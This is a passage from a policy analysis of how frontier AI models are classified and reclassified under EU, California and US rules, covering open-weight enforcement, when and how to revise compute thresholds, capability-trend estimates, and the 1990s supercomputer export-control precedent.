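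Proof that safeguards hold doesn't lower a model's classification in the EU either, although it can help to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Providers have a formal right to reassessment only for models that the Commission designated individually. A provider may also have little reason to ask, because it still has the same kind of duties for its newer models and can retire the old one. Officials have reason to be cautious too, since the public would probably blame them more for exempting a model that then caused harm than for requiring unnecessary paperwork.

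The nearest public example is the US Commerce Department's decision in June to lift its restrictions on Anthropic's two products. The department acted after Anthropic made commitments and improved a safeguard, so the case doesn't show what evidence about a model's abilities would have been enough to lift the restrictions.

The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter suggested a less formal route. They had written it assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have the heavier duties, so they asked the Commission to state in its enforcement priorities that these duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier. An overtaken model would stay in the class, but its provider would have much less to do. The weakness is that a risk doesn't disappear when better models arrive, especially if the older model has poor safeguards.

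### Why open weights make a move up hard to enforce

When a closed model moves to a higher class, its developer can add filters, limit who uses it or switch it off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 within hours. The AI Act lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The developer of an open-weight model can take down its own download page and warn users, but it can't change or delete the copies people already have.

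A regulator could still impose duties on companies that sell services based on the model and ask hosting platforms to remove it. That would reduce casual misuse, but a criminal group with a copy on its own computers could keep using it. The developer also can't see what people do with such copies, so it may never learn about an incident it would have to report.

Open weights make some evidence easier to get, because anyone can test the model with new tools or further training, and the same version remains available for comparison years later. But this evidence arrives after release, when the copies can no longer be controlled. It therefore makes sense to test an open-weight model more thoroughly before release, including with its refusals removed, and to treat a score just below a threshold as if it were above it.

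| Evidence | What it can change | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| Better tools or prompts raise the model's scores | The EU class of a model below the compute threshold; the model report of one already in the class | The provider; the Commission |
| Independent tests or reviews reveal a dangerous ability or weak reasoning | The same, and access to the model under US export law | The Commission, perhaps after an alert from its scientific panel; the US Commerce Department |
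| A serious incident or near miss | The model report and the safeguards; the EU class only if the incident reveals new abilities or reach; never the class in California | The provider; the AI Office; California can sue |
| Many more people or businesses use the model | The EU class, through designation | The Commission |
| Safeguards fail | The provider's duties to reduce risk in the EU, but not the class; access under US export law | The provider; the Commission; the US Commerce Department |
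| Safeguards hold | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable in the EU, but not the class; the lifting of a US restriction | The provider; the US Commerce Department |
| Newer models overtake the model | The EU class, if the Commission designated the model individually | The provider can ask; the Commission decides |

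## Revising the thresholds and the reference models

Newer models can make a threshold or reference model out of date. When officials revise or replace it, they may move dozens of models between classes on the same day, without new evidence about any of them.

### Who can change the yardstick

Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts amending the 10^25 threshold when this is necessary for it to "reflect the state of the art". The Commission judges when an amendment is necessary, and must consult experts from the member states before adopting one. The European Parliament or the Council can then block the act by objecting within three months, and either can extend this period by another three.

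The Commission can also add benchmarks and indicators, such as a test score to supplement the operation count. The Act names better algorithms and more efficient hardware as developments that might call for a change, but it doesn't specify whether the threshold should go up or down.

The Commission has changed nothing so far. In July 2025 it planned to brief member states that September on updating the threshold, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. A review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*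 (2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update by April. In early December the threshold was still 10^25, and no draft act to change it appears to be public.

Under the scoring method that Hobbhahn and colleagues propose, the regulator would update the benchmarks, the instructions for running them and the cut-off score every six months. The new cut-off would fall between the weakest model that still counts as one of the most advanced and the strongest model that doesn't. Models that fell below it would lose their high-impact status. In the trial, seven models would have lost that status on the day the reference switched from GPT-4o to o1-preview, although none of them had changed.

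Under California's SB 53, the Department of Technology carries out a yearly review, first due by January 1, 2027, but it can only recommend changes. The 10^26 threshold stays the same unless legislators amend the law. The department must consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, and it should prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let a developer know early whether the law will apply. These preferences favour training compute over capability tests, even if the tests become a much better guide to danger.

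Executive Order 14409 directs officials to develop and "maintain" a classified benchmarking process, but there is no public timetable for revising it. Maintaining the tests can accidentally change how much ability a model needs to be covered. Suppose a model is covered if it scores 60%, and the leading models now score nearly 100%. If officials replace the easy tasks with harder ones and leave the threshold at 60%, a model needs more ability to reach it. To keep the threshold at the same level of ability, they would have to run older models on the new tasks and find the score that corresponds to the old 60%. Outsiders can't check whether they do this.

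The FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill, has the most detailed revision clause. Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, an Under Secretary of Commerce could raise the compute threshold, as well as the revenue and spending thresholds for the heavier duties, but could not lower any of them. The bill prints the compute threshold as "10✖26", and the summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan confirms that this means 10^26. At least every two years, the Under Secretary would have to decide whether an increase was warranted and publish the decision and the reasons for it. An increase would take effect at least 180 days after final publication.

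This delay is a little odd, because lawmakers usually delay a rule to give companies time to prepare for new duties, and an increase can only remove duties. A developer whose models the government no longer considered a catastrophic risk would keep its duties for about six more months.

| Yardstick | Who decides | How often | On what evidence | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU's 10^25 threshold | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | When necessary | Technological developments, such as better algorithms or hardware | Either |
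| Cut-off score in the Joint Research Centre study (a proposal) | The enforcement authority, perhaps with an expert group | Every six months | Benchmark scores of the leading models | Up, in practice |
| California's 10^26 threshold | The legislature, after a recommendation | A recommendation every year | Technical developments, other laws and standards, and public input | Either |
| Classified US cyber threshold | The Director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials | No public timetable | Secret tests | Not public |
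| FRONTIER Act's 10^26 threshold (a bill) | An Under Secretary of Commerce | A review at least every two years | Catastrophic risk, efficiency, costs, inflation and the effect on companies | Up only |

### How fast a yardstick ages

METR's time horizons suggest how far these schedules could fall behind. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. If this pace continues, time horizons will grow about 3-fold in six months, 10-fold in a year and 100-fold in two years.

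These numbers only illustrate the pace of change. None of the rules in the table uses time horizons to classify models, and a model's danger doesn't increase in proportion to the length of the tasks it can do.

Estimates of the pace also go out of date. In January, METR (2026) had put the doubling time at about 196 days, or 6.5 months, over the full period of its data. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates time horizons for hacking tasks, defined as the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that these horizons were doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI couldn't tell whether this was a single jump or the start of a faster trend.

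| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in six months | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025, hacking | 8 months | 1.7-fold | 2.8-fold | 8-fold |
| METR, January 2026, mostly software | 6.5 months | 1.9-fold | 3.6-fold | 13-fold |
| AISI, February 2026, hacking | 4.7 months | 2.4-fold | 5.9-fold | 34-fold |
| METR, November 2026, mostly software | 3.6 months | 3.2-fold | 10-fold | 102-fold |

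A regulator that planned a two-year schedule around AISI's first estimate would have expected 8-fold growth. Three months later, AISI's new estimate implied 34-fold growth over two years.

A model's time horizon is less certain than the rate at which horizons grow. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to account for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people typically differ from each other, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3, which is more than four months of progress at the November pace. A rule that covered every model with a horizon above ten hours, for example, could therefore start applying several months too early or too late.

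The tests also become too easy as models improve. AISI's suite of short hacking tasks has only six that take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though the institute limited how much text a model could process per task. Without that limit, success rates are so high that the institute can't calculate a time horizon. The institute also runs longer simulated attacks on small company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. A later version of Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both ranges the institute had at the time, and the institute started building harder ones. By December 1, two models had solved the hardest range, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

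A named reference model can also become outdated. Logan Graham, who leads testing of Mythos at Anthropic, predicted that within a year Mythos would "probably look quite dumb" next to newer models, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. A regulator that wanted to track the leading models would then need a new reference.

### The precedent of computer exports

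The United States has revised a numerical limit on rapidly improving technology before. In the 1990s it controlled exports of powerful computers, which other countries might use to design nuclear weapons or break codes. Officials measured a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. In 1994 they raised the threshold for classifying a computer as a supercomputer from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS.

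In October 1995 the Clinton administration announced a new system that sorted countries into four groups. The third group included Russia, China, India and Pakistan. Civilian buyers there could get computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, and military buyers up to 2,000.

The main evidence was a study by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart at Stanford University. They concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too widely available for the government to control, and that the same would be true of 7,000 MTOPS computers by 1997. Their claim concerned foreign availability, which is whether buyers can get equivalent products without American permission. If they can, a licence requirement costs American companies sales without keeping the technology from anyone.

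In 1998 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the study lacked empirical evidence for this conclusion. Subsidiaries of American companies, which had to follow US rules, dominated the market overseas. The few foreign competitors were mostly in countries with similar controls. The auditors' analysis suggested that countries in the third group could not readily get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without restrictions. The study also hadn't assessed how those countries could use faster computers for military purposes, and the government had raised the limits without assessing this itself.

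By then Congress had intervened, after American computers reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. From late 1997, exporters had to notify the government before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to the third group. The president could raise that figure, but only 180 days after sending Congress a report justifying the change, the same delay as in the FRONTIER Act.

President Clinton announced higher limits in July 1999, but the mandatory delay kept the threshold for notices from rising until January 2000. In between, Apple released the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer fast enough to fall under the old notice requirement. Congress cut the delay to 60 days in late 2000.

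The limits, meanwhile, rose faster and faster:

| Announced | Licence-free limit for civilian buyers in the third group |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 MTOPS |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |

The limit grew 27-fold in just over six years, doubling about every 16 months on average. But the growth was uneven. The limit stayed the same for almost four years, then increased on five occasions over the next two and a half years.

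Raising the limit could not fix the main problem with the measure, which was that buyers could connect many small computers, each below the limit, into a cluster that did the work of a large one. In December 2000 the auditors called the control system ineffective and MTOPS outdated, but the government did not replace MTOPS until April 2006.

The new measure, adjusted peak performance, gave more weight to specialised supercomputers. Officials multiplied a machine's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by 0.9 if it used vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and by 0.3 if it used ordinary ones. The first threshold was 0.75. A machine with a peak speed of 2 trillion operations per second therefore scored 1.8 with vector processors, above the threshold, and 0.6 with ordinary ones, below it.

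In 1995 officials had an argument that controls were becoming impractical, but not much evidence about what would happen if they relaxed them. The EU could make a similar mistake. Dozens of models now exceed 10^25 FLOP, which is a good reason to worry about the AI Office's workload but doesn't show that those models are safe. The Commission would need test results and incident reports to show that.

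Regulators kept using MTOPS for more than five years after auditors judged it a poor measure, partly because changing a threshold is much easier than agreeing on a new measure. Training compute could also stay in use long after it is found to be a poor measure.

The parallel is inexact because a computer's theoretical speed is fixed when it leaves the factory, while a model can become more capable after release through better tools or further training. Also, exporters needed a licence for computers above the limit, whereas the EU's threshold imposes duties but doesn't require permission to sell.

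### Frequent or rare revision

The argument for frequent revision is that AI is changing quickly. In June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that assumptions about cyber risk could become outdated "in months, not years", according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026).

The same problem affects compute thresholds. Erben and colleagues note that the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year from 2018 to 2024. If that trend continued, a threshold meant to identify the leading models would have to allow for about twofold growth if it were updated every six months, but 16- to 25-fold growth if it were updated every two years. A regulator that updates every two years has to choose between a high threshold that misses most of the leading models at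 the start and a low one that catches far too many models by the end.

But revising a threshold can disrupt companies' plans. Training a large model takes two to six months, so a company might plan a model under one threshold and finish it under another. For each revision, officials also have to collect evidence, consult companies and perhaps run old models on new tests. If they did this every month, they would have less time to examine the models themselves.

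Erben and colleagues suggest reviews twice a year, with a permanent body of experts that follows developments between reviews and can call an extra one after a breakthrough. The regulator could make changes easier to plan for by publishing a non-binding forecast of where the threshold will probably be and setting a minimum time between ordinary changes. Companies might still time a training run or a disclosure to influence a review, but this seems less serious than leaving the threshold unchanged for years.

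A regulator can update different parts of its classification system on different schedules. For example, it could replace tests as soon as the leading models solve them, as AISI tries to do, but change the legal threshold only once or twice a year. Developers would then have a stable rule, and officials would have up-to-date evidence when they next revised it.

### Automatic or discretionary change

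A regulator could avoid repeated decisions by writing a formula into the rule, such as one that ties the threshold to the largest training run. Nobody would have to lobby for an update or wait for one. But the threshold would change only when the quantities in the formula did. If developers could train equally capable models with a tenth of the compute, and the largest run stayed the same size, the threshold would stay the same too. Companies could also move the threshold by choosing which figures to disclose.

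A formula based on a past trend can overshoot. Suppose that when Grok 4 came out in July 2025, a regulator had assumed that the largest training run would keep growing fourfold a year from that model's 5 × 10^26 operations. The formula would have projected a largest run of about 2.5 × 10^27 operations by September 2026, but Grok 4's was still the largest that Epoch AI knew of then, though larger runs may have been kept secret. A threshold set at a tenth of the projected figure would have been 2.5 × 10^26, five times as high as a threshold set at a tenth of Grok 4's figure.

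Discretion lets officials consider evidence that no formula includes, such as a serious incident or a new way to train small models, but it also lets them do nothing. Throughout the debate over whether 10^25 is out of date, the Commission has had the power to revise its threshold, and it doesn't have to explain publicly why it hasn't. Political pressure can also influence the result. France and Germany want to help local companies, which may be a legitimate aim but isn't evidence about what a model trained with 10^25 operations can do.

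A default with an override would combine some of the advantages. For example, a law could double the threshold every year unless the regulator published evidence for a different figure. The threshold would then keep rising even if officials were busy or divided, and they would have to justify any departure from the schedule. The FRONTIER Act has a weaker version, since the Under Secretary would have to publish a decision at each review, even if it was to leave the threshold alone. That requirement would be useful in the EU as well.

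### Raising or lowering a compute threshold

Most proposals would raise thresholds. Erben and colleagues suggest raising the EU's threshold to 10^26. Under Kumar and Manning's median forecast, this would cut the number of models above the threshold at the end of 2026 by about two-thirds. If models just above a threshold keep showing little risk in tests, that is also a good reason to raise it.

Lowering a threshold is harder because it brings in old models as well as new ones. Suppose the EU lowered its threshold to 5 × 10^24 to catch efficient new models that match the leading ones. It would also catch far weaker models from several years ago that used the same amount of compute much less efficiently. Erben and colleagues therefore treat lowering as a last resort. A regulator could apply the lower threshold only to models trained after a certain date, but this would complicate the rule.

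Whether a threshold should go up or down depends on what has changed and what the threshold is for. When compute gets cheaper, more companies can afford to train models above the threshold, but a model trained with 10^26 operations is no more capable than before. The threshold still covers every model it was meant to cover, plus more models from smaller companies. Officials may want to raise it to spare those companies or reduce their own workload, but they have no reason to lower it, so a rule that only allows increases works well enough.

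As algorithms improve, a model below the threshold can be as dangerous as those above it. Regulators would have to lower the threshold to keep covering such models.

The table shows how far these two aims can diverge if the price of compute halves every two years and the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. The second rate is purely illustrative. The starting point is Heim and Koessler's estimate that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in 2024.

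| Year | Cost of 10^26 operations | Threshold that still corresponds to $70 million | Threshold that still catches the ability 10^26 gave in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $70 million | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 2026 | $35 million | 2 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 2028 | $17.5 million | 4 × 10^26 | 6.3 × 10^24 |

By 2028 the two thresholds differ by a factor of 64. A regulator that mainly wants to spare small companies should use the threshold in the third column, while one that wants to catch models with a particular dangerous ability should use the one in the fourth.

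The FRONTIER Act's threshold is supposed to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk. The Under Secretary must take algorithmic efficiency into account but cannot lower the threshold below 10^26 operations. If better algorithms made a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations dangerous, the evidence would point to a lower threshold, but only Congress could lower it.

There are some reasons to accept this limit. A company below the threshold would know that no official could bring it under the law by lowering the threshold, and Congress may want to reserve for itself the power to extend the law to more companies. Better defences could also make an ability less dangerous by the time small models have it. And if the leading developers put their efficiency gains into larger models, as they have tended to do, the most capable models will probably stay above the threshold anyway.

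These reasons would be more convincing if the bill had another way to reach a dangerous model below the threshold, as the EU does by letting the Commission designate one. The bill's emergency orders allow the government to suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, but they apply only to frontier models, which are those above 10^26. The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers in this area, a provision its sponsors aim at laws such as California's. If the bill passed, California's yearly review could still recommend a lower threshold, but the state might not be able to apply it.

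Congress could close the gap by letting the Under Secretary lower the threshold for models trained after the change. Or it could leave the threshold alone and add a power to designate individual models based on test results. The second option seems better because it could cover one dangerous small model without adding duties for every harmless model trained with the same compute.
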